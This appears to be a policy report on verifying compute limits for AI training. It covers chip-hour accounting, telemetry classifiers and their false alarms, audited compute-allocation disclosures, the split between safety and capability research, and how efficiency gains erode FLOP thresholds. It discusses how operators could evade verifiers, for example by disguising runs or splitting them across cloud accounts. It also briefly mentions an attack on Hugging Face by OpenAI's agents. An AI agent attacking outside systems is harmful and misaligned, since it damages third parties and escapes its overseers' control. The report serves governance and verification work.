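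Generating text needs little arithmetic, but Rahman and Tajdari's tests showed that reading long prompts uses a chip in nearly the same way as training. A chip that reads prompts quickly therefore has much of the arithmetic capacity that training needs, so the designer would have to block particular operations to prevent training. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips would restrict the operations needed for training and could be set up to run only approved models.

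The strictest version would build one model's weights into the chip's wiring. According to Mint, such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because new models replace old ones quickly. A pause would remove that problem. But this design would put a copy of the weights in every chip sold, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read them out.

Changing the chips would also leave developers other ways to improve a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that extra computation during inference can make up for a smaller training run, and that no current regime puts obligations on inference. Inference-only chips would make that computation cheaper.

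### The end of a pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing capacity left unused under a pause agreement could cause a very fast advance once the agreement ended. Inference-only chips would partly address this risk, since operators couldn't use them for training after the pause.

They might also make the agreement more stable while it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing capacity keeps growing. As capacity grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the most advanced models, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries could sustain cooperation for only about 19 months. If factories stopped making training-capable chips, the capacity available for a secret project would grow much more slowly. The 19-month figure comes from a theoretical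 model, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact number.

In Mint, Holliday and Fithian list caveats to their plan. Governments would need a complete enough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip plants. Companies that already have advanced models could become monopolists, and politicians might lose patience with the pause. Holliday and Fithian also assume that both the United States and China want a pause and would keep to it if they could verify it.

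Existing chips remain the largest practical problem. If manufacturers stopped making training-capable chips and 5 percent of the current 15 million H100-equivalents failed each year, about 9 million would still work after ten years. Operators would have to scrap them much sooner, and Fithian accepts that governments would need to verify in the meantime that these chips weren't being used for training. Until then, the verifier would still depend on power meters, network taps and the chips' own readings.

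## Putting the records together and accounting for every chip-hour

Power meters, network taps and the chips' own readings each test part of an operator's claims. A verifier can combine them to check the whole account, much as a financial auditor checks a company's books. The inventory gives the number of chip-hours the operator had, the operator says how it used them, and the verifier looks for other evidence of each use. Any chip-hours still unaccounted for could have gone into a secret training run.

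### One month at the example site

The example site's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. The table shows how an account for that month might look. All the figures except the total are invented.

| Entry | Operator's figure (million chip-hours) | Other evidence | Amount the evidence supports (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total available | 72.0 | Inventory, delivery dates, inspections | 72.0 |
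| Idle or under repair | 5.0 | Power meters, repair records | 4.5 |
| Inference | 46.0 | Traffic leaving the building, customers' bills | 43.0 |
| Training | 18.0 | Rhythm in the power draw, traffic between units | 18.0 |
| Unexplained | 3.0 | | 6.5 |

Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so a verifier can use rack power meters to check whether chips were idle. Here, racks that the operator listed as idle drew nearly full power for half a million chip-hours, so the verifier rejects that part of the claim.

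Inference is harder to convert into chip-hours. At the speeds Cankaya calculated, an H100 writes about 5.4 million tokens an hour, so 43 million chip-hours would produce about 233 trillion tokens. If the customers' bills add up to that many tokens, and the site sent out about 180 Gbit/s on average, those records leave the operator's other 3 million chip-hours unexplained. The operator may have a slower model, which the verifier can test by timing the declared model in the operator's setup.

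The training entry would keep 25,000 chips busy all month. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The power record should show the pattern typical of training throughout the month. The formula 6 × P × D should give a similar total, where P is the declared model's parameter count and D is the number of tokens in the declared training text.

The verifier can't account for 6.5 million chip-hours, more than twice the operator's own figure. Chips running at peak speed for that long could have done about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the 5 × 10^25 that Baker and colleagues' buffer would allow. But a secret run can last for months, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained computation from each month. If this happened every month, the total would pass 5 × 10^25 in the third month, and the verifier would send inspectors.

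The inspectors could pick 300 chip-hours at random from those three months and ask for the job record of each. If 3,200 chips had been secretly training throughout, about ten of the 300 would come from those chips. To hide them, the operator would need false records that agreed with the power readings and with what its staff told the inspectors.

This kind of account also needs operators to declare inference and small training runs, which the running example doesn't require. The states would have to add that requirement, or let operators volunteer the figures when the verifier has questions. Cankaya and colleagues' hashing system could supply much of the evidence. It is designed to show that no undeclared work ran on a known cluster, but it doesn't determine whether the declared work was allowed.

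### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, even a detector with a small error rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips are secretly being used for training, and the verifier runs the telemetry classifier from Rahman and Tajdari on every chip. On ordinary work, the classifier detected 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other runs. At those rates it would flag 989 of the training chips and 3,029 of the others, so about a quarter of its 4,018 flags would be correct.

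In the study, 97.4 percent of the classifier's positive results were correct. The main difference is that training made up 867 of the study's 1,404 runs but only 1 percent of the work at this imaginary site. If 3,200 chips at the site were training, enough to reach the threshold in a year at peak speed, about half of the flags would be correct.

The classifier gives the probability that a chip is training, so the verifier can adjust this balance by choosing the probability at which to flag a chip. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training runs to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud company would probably flag only the clearest cases, to avoid accusing its customers.

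Repeating the test helps a great deal if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one test doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. The verifier could then act only on chips that the classifier flags every time.

| Rule for acting | Training chips flagged (of 1,000) | Honest chips flagged (of 99,000) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
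| Flags in two independent tests | 978 | 93 | 91% |
| Flags in three independent tests | 967 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Flags in three tests, with 1,980 honest chips whose work always looks like training | 967 | 1,980 | 33% |

The last row is probably closer to reality. If the classifier mistakes a chip that reads long prompts all day for one that is training, it will probably repeat the mistake in later tests. Repeated tests also don't help if the operator has a disguise that works every time.

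A different kind of evidence may help more, because it may fail for different reasons. Suppose a traffic test flagged 90 percent of training chips and 5 percent of other chips (invented figures). If its errors were independent of the classifier's, counting only chips flagged by both would leave 890 real cases and 151 false ones, but would lose 99 real cases that the classifier had caught.

Two sources can also share a weakness. Overnight document processing, for example, could produce both a training-like power rhythm and regular bursts on the network. Sources the operator controls are worse, because the operator can falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed log. Agreement between the operator's job records and the chips' readings is weak evidence if both pass through the same host.

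Suppose the monthly figures for idle time, inference and training could be wrong by 0.5, 3 and 1 million chip-hours respectively. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the combined error would be about 3.2 million (the square root of the sum of their squares). But a cheating operator would skew all three figures in its favour, so the verifier should add the errors and allow for 4.5 million.

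### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the group that wrote the Plan A scenario proposed that AI companies regularly publish accounts of this kind. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes reports, checked by an outside auditor, that show how a company divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. The reports are meant to support "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

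Lifland says the auditor must verify that the compute it can see matches the claimed split, and that the company has no other compute. He argues that nearly every proposal for pacing needs this, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised to wait some months before its own researchers use a new model could break that promise on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

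In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a procedure in which the company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type and time window, along with details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner, code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
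| Inference for customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, the work under watch |

The log would also include transcripts of inference, except where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data. The company would then convert all its chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much compute sat idle, and sort the rest. AI tools and staff would together decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

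In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent serves customers but also feeds into training, so they count it as capabilities work. Classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle.

The company might publish such a split every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had hidden capabilities work in 10 percent of the compute reported for non-capabilities projects, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered it, though someone would still have to recognise the work from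 the description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect the threat of liability to make executives and boards check their figures more carefully.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. A company could also drift into misreporting without anyone explicitly lying, by labelling doubtful projects as safety work or moving research onto another company's chips. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, but no such system exists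 yet. In a version posted on the group's blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

### What a 6 percent error would allow

Suppose the error leaves the auditor unable to account for 6 percent of a company's chip-hours, and the company has a million H100-class chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so this company would have 5 percent of it.

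At about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, the million chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Six percent of that is about 7.6 × 10^26, enough for seven training runs at the example threshold of 10^26. The table gives the share of a year's chip-hours needed for one run, and the stricter share a verifier would use if it assumed peak speed and applied Baker and colleagues' buffer.

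| Chips in the account | Share that reaches 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | Share that reaches 5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 20,000,000 (the world) | 0.04% | 0.008% |

A percentage error that is harmless at a small company can therefore make the accounting useless at a large one. A fixed limit in FLOP gets harder to check by accounting as the world builds more chips, because the acceptable percentage error shrinks in proportion.

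A cap on the share of compute spent on research is much less sensitive to accounting errors. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities R&D at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates AI progress. With an error of 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That is still less than a third of the 66 percent in their example without a cap, so most of the slowdown would remain.

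A cap on a share of compute also depends on the total, and a company could use chips it left out of its books. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, including rented capacity, which provides a rough outside check. If a company reported a much lower total, an auditor could ask it to explain the difference.

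*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects any reliance on aggregate figures, arguing that total training FLOP or the split between training and inference is little help in telling whether a determined state is secretly developing AI. It calls for tamper-resistant evidence of each job, which would make the accounting much more precise but require far more equipment.

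### Safety research and capability research

The proposed cap also requires the auditor to know why a company ran a job, which power, traffic and chip readings can't show. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests may use the same chips for the same number of hours as fine-tuning it to write better code, and the power draw would follow the same pattern. An AI agent that writes training software for the company's researchers runs on the same kind of inference as one that writes software for a bank.

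Cloud companies have the same limitation. Heim and colleagues say that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to show whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. But a cloud company would need the customer's code and data to find out what kind of data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

Even with the code, auditors would disagree about many projects. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that a regulator would find the line very difficult to draw, because most research mixes the two aims and companies know much more about their own work than the regulator does. For example, a better method for checking a model's answers could make the model safer and also give its developer a better way to train it.

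To get around the problem for part of a company's compute, the post proposes requiring the company to use a minimum share for safety research and to publish the results and nearly all of the code. If the company used that share for capabilities research, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the benefit. But it might keep its best models and methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it to perhaps 25 percent if the results are useful.

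Inference for customers can also hide research. Another company could buy access to the model, use it to generate and filter training data, and sell the data back. The group proposes that AI companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors would need access like that of a senior employee, although the group thinks interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

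Without a copy of the weights, an auditor can read a job's code and dataset names, check the record of which agent launched it, and ask its owner what it was for. An operator could give a rival state meter readings and counts with little risk, but sharing the code would show competitors how the company trains its models.

### Who would do the auditing

The closest thing to such an audit so far took place at Anthropic. The company gave METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses AI systems, access to internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

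Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up.

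In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, responding to Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that it would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. The essay doesn't discuss compute disclosures, but auditors of those disclosures would face the same problems unless a law guaranteed their access.

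Who pays for verification is a related concern. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the AI tokens, worth about $400,000, that METR used in its inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

Some supporters of preparing for a slowdown don't want compulsory disclosure of research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), ask companies to publish general information about AI research voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, proposed in August 2026 that companies move resources away from risky research only after automated research crosses a danger threshold. At that point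 an auditor would still need to know where the compute went, so the two designs differ mainly in when the accounting has to start.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require pacing almost immediately, but a reader replied on its blog that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one.

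### A run divided among cloud accounts

Accounting for one company's chips can miss a run that uses several companies' chips. For example, a developer could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among five cloud companies, using a different name at each, so that each company sees only 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2025) study this tactic of splitting or altering work to avoid regulation. They derive a detection method from realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can see, and conclude that detection is likely feasible. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method fails if customers can disguise their share of the run from each cloud company.

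In the example, a verifier applying the buffer of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need at least three of the five companies to recognise their part. If each did so 98.9 percent of the time, the verifier would almost never fail. If the developer used a disguise that each company caught only 43 percent of the time, the lowest rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the chance that at least three would catch it would fall to 37 percent. These figures assume that the companies' errors are independent, but all five might well use the same classifier.

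Someone also has to see all five records. Each cloud company could send a central body the customer's identity, the number of chips, the dates and the type of work, but none of the customer's code. The central body would add up the compute used by accounts with the same owner. It could also look for signs that accounts may share an owner, such as one account starting as another stops, or a transfer of several terabytes between them that could be a partly trained model.

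Matching accounts by pattern produces false links. Among 1,000 large training customers there are almost 500,000 possible pairs. If 0.1 percent of unrelated pairs happened to look connected (an invented figure), the central body would have about 500 false links to investigate. Reliable records of who owns each customer would remove most of that work. The new US export rule on remote access requires ownership checks, which would help provide these records.

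Heim and colleagues add two conditions. The rules must count a company's use of its own chips like any other customer's, because some AI companies own their data centers or have exclusive deals with a cloud company. Enough countries must also take part, or developers will rent wherever nobody keeps records. Heim and colleagues also mention possible competition concerns, but expect little effect because the rules would cover only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more.

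### How much doubt to accept

A complete account of a state's chip-hours would be very useful to its rivals. In August 2026, Daley argued in War on the Rocks that each added measure of assurance may expose strategic secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Daley's test case, the United States and China, is close to the running example.

A monitor checking a limit on AI might ask about inventories, connections between chips, utilization and network traffic. From the answers, it could learn how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centers fall between the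 two because they are large and visible but do permitted and forbidden work on the same machines.

Reporting only totals exposes less information, but a series of totals can still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of broken chips can reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images and hiring records. It could also keep them and analyse them years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what its records might reveal later as well as now.

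Daley concludes that engineers can't decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

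The states would also have to decide what share of chip-hours can go unexplained. For a million chips, a tolerance of 6 percent leaves room for seven runs a year at the threshold. A tolerance of 0.16 percent leaves too little for even one, but each state would have to show the other far more of its job records. Domestic opponents could then cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if both sides expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Then early warning of a large run could be worth some exposure. To limit that exposure, Daley proposes a design rule called "filterability", under which the system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitor might learn, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls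 it conjecture whether compute monitoring could meet that standard against a hostile state.

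## Why a fixed compute limit loses force as algorithms improve

A verifier who could account for every chip-hour would know how much computation an operator had done, but not how capable a model it could produce. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a limit stays at 10^26 FLOP, the models that developers can train below it get better every year.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how many times fewer FLOP a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a developer needed 10^26 FLOP last year and needs 2 × 10^25 this year, efficiency has improved fivefold. Better training data may account for much of such improvement, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress".

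### How researchers measure it

Any estimate requires knowing how much compute each model's developer used, how well the model performs and when it came out. Developers often keep the compute figure secret.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Researchers fit a line through these models' compute over time, and the slope gives the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach that score.

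The other method fits a formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the score, F is the training compute, k is how much the score gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with the same recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same score a year later can therefore reduce ln F by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about six times less compute. The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×.

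### Leaders and followers

The FLOP needed for a given ability falls faster for developers who are catching up. They know the ability is within reach, can copy published methods, and can train on text written by the stronger model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the first method on models from 2023 to 2025 to measure this catch-up rate. The median of its lines gives 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores gives about 60×.

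A single model can distort these trend lines. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, using a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. The line for that score implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year, although nobody's algorithms improved tenfold in that week. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44× per year and left the median at 16×. The reader still thought the method overstated catch-up, but forecast that the same kind of measurement would show a 13-fold fall in compute over the next year.

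The oldest estimate in wide use comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the main training run on a huge body of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes it among the estimates it pools, and gives the result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead used the cost of running models. It found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold a year after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

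| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in FLOP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× at first, 1.5–64× with updated data |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Strongest models at each date | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most efficient models at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
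| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |

Epoch AI calls the evidence on algorithmic progress "pretty shoddy" but thinks algorithms are likely becoming several times more efficient each year, because different methods of estimating the rate roughly agree.

### What a 10^26 model costs two years later

Suppose a worrying ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The table shows how much compute it would take later, and how long 1,000 H100s would need to supply it at 40 percent utilization.

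| Yearly fall | FLOP after one year | FLOP after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 325 days |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 29 days |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 hours |

The same 1,000 chips would have needed eight years at the start. The cost falls a little faster than the number of FLOP required, because a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

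The agreement in the running example would not require anyone to declare the runs in the last two columns. If the states lowered the threshold to cover the 6× case, the verifier would have to detect much smaller runs.

| Evidence | 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of a world chip list, for a 95% chance of noticing that the chips are missing | 450 | 45,000 |
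| Satellite images of a separate site | 150 MW, hard to hide | 1.5 MW, easily missed |
| Meter on the example site's supply | Strong training rhythm | 1% of the chips; tests stopped at a run using 20% of the variable power |
| Taps between 256-chip units | About 390 units exchanging data | 4 units exchanging data |
| Classifier on each chip's readings | Nearly every chip flagged | About three false flags for each real one |
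| Share of the site's chip-hours | All | 1% |

Evidence collected close to the chips remains the most reliable. The run would still fill whole racks, so a power meter on the right rack would record its rhythm, and a tap on the right network links would pick up the data exchanged between chips. If the run were at a hidden site, the verifier would have to rely on the chip count and insiders. An operator willing to take a year could use about 90 H100s at peak speed instead of 3,200.

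In the 60× case, 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, could finish the run in 51 days. Even the MIRI draft treaty lets people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A FLOP limit also assumes that bigger runs make stronger models, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a prominent exception. It scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5. If so, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

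Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the further training that follows the main run, or pre-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would match an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI probably hadn't yet learned to apply the techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, and competition left it little time to try.

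The figures cover only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Inspectors checking a limit on each run would have seen compute fall, and would have had to track all research compute to see the growth.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay small for much more than a year. William Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. That would amount to at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips were at least as fast as H100s and ran at 40 percent utilization.

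Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61× as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Under a single FLOP threshold, the most skilled developer can therefore train a much better model than the least skilled one.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

States could lower the limit each year to match efficiency gains, but they would have to choose a rate, and estimates run from 3× to 60× a year. If they divided a limit of 10^26 FLOP by 3 each year and the true rate was 6×, after three years the limit would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the capability it was meant to prevent would need only 4.6 × 10^23. If they divided it by 60 each year and the true rate was 3×, after one year it would restrict runs 20 times smaller than it needed to.

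The researcher Sara Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports, and a fixed schedule would have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues instead let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They also set the initial thresholds low, partly because they expect 10^24 FLOP to produce a more capable model when the agreement begins than it does today.

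Lower thresholds apply to more developers. Under the MIRI draft, a developer needs approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s could complete in 37 days at 40 percent utilization. The European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion weights, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would also need approval, though it is far smaller than the leading companies' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information during checks.

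People who only use AI models would notice little, since inference on existing models stays legal. The burden on developers depends on what they have to do when a run reaches the threshold. In the running example, they would only have to declare the run, which is much easier to accept than the ban in the MIRI draft.

The verifier's workload would grow quickly in any case. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5× a year. If the threshold also fell by a factor of six each year, the ratio between the compute of the largest runs and the threshold would grow 30-fold annually. Most runs between the two would be routine work, and the verifier would have to process their declarations along with those of the few that matter.

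### Testing what models can do

States could also base duties on a model's abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests using compute only as an initial filter for choosing which models to evaluate more closely. Outside testers can work from a model's answers, so an operator could allow testing without handing over the weights.

However, testing happens after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Barnett argues that a developer can't convincingly prove to other states that it has deleted every copy of such a model, because the weights of even the top open models take up only about 1 TB. An operator who trained a model in secret wouldn't submit it for testing.

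Tests would be more useful for deciding when to move the threshold. If testers examined every declared model and found that a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP had reached a level that used to take 10^26, the states would have direct evidence for a fivefold cut. They would also need to notice if progress suddenly sped up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, software that tracked test scores detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise. It also reported a speed-up in 38 percent of simulations that contained none, so states that cut the threshold at every alarm would often cut it needlessly.

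### Capping research compute

Efficiency gains come from experiments, which use chips. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A cap on research compute might therefore slow the efficiency gains that weaken a fixed compute limit. Larsen and Dean propose a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, and auditing it would require the job-by-job accounts they describe.

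Lifland gives another reason for such a cap. If a rule only delays large training runs, researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The unused improvements build up into a "software overhang", which could cause a burst of progress once regulators approve the next run. A rival could also steal the improvements.

The evidence is mixed on whether capping research compute would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. A cap at either the speed of eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments for the original Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about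 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed could do in 11 hours. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation to develop, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently.

However, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5× a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might have a real effect. Barnett's figures also omit failed experiments and most of the later work of confirming that an idea works in large models.

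That later work may matter most. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A cap would probably leave researchers with plenty of ideas but fewer chances to find out which ones work at large scale. It would also push them towards methods suited to small runs, the methods a secret project could use most easily.

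Barnett's later paper concludes that governments would need some legal restrictions on research, as well as compute rules, to restrain AI for more than a few months. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly. But a state might still refuse access to its classified programs, and tracking people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

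### Why compute may still hold back the frontier

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) suggests that some efficiency gains are greater for larger runs, whereas the decay table assumes they are the same at every size. The researchers trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of model, to the same levels of accuracy. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The other improvements they tested, mostly from after 2017, gave a combined gain of less than 10× and helped about equally at every size.

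One extrapolation to the scale of 2023 attributes 88 percent of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of the apparently steady supply of new ideas was therefore an old idea producing larger gains as developers used more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown in which gains that don't depend on scale total only 2.6× over 2012 to 2023, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

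That figure is probably too low for a verifier to rely on. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, while the extrapolation runs to 10^23. The experiments also leave out gains from post-training, which were decisive for GPT-5. AI abilities improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

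*Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds a similar split in finished models. At the frontier, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers added only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of as much as 8,000. A fixed limit would therefore do much more to slow the strongest models than to stop other developers from matching the abilities of earlier models.

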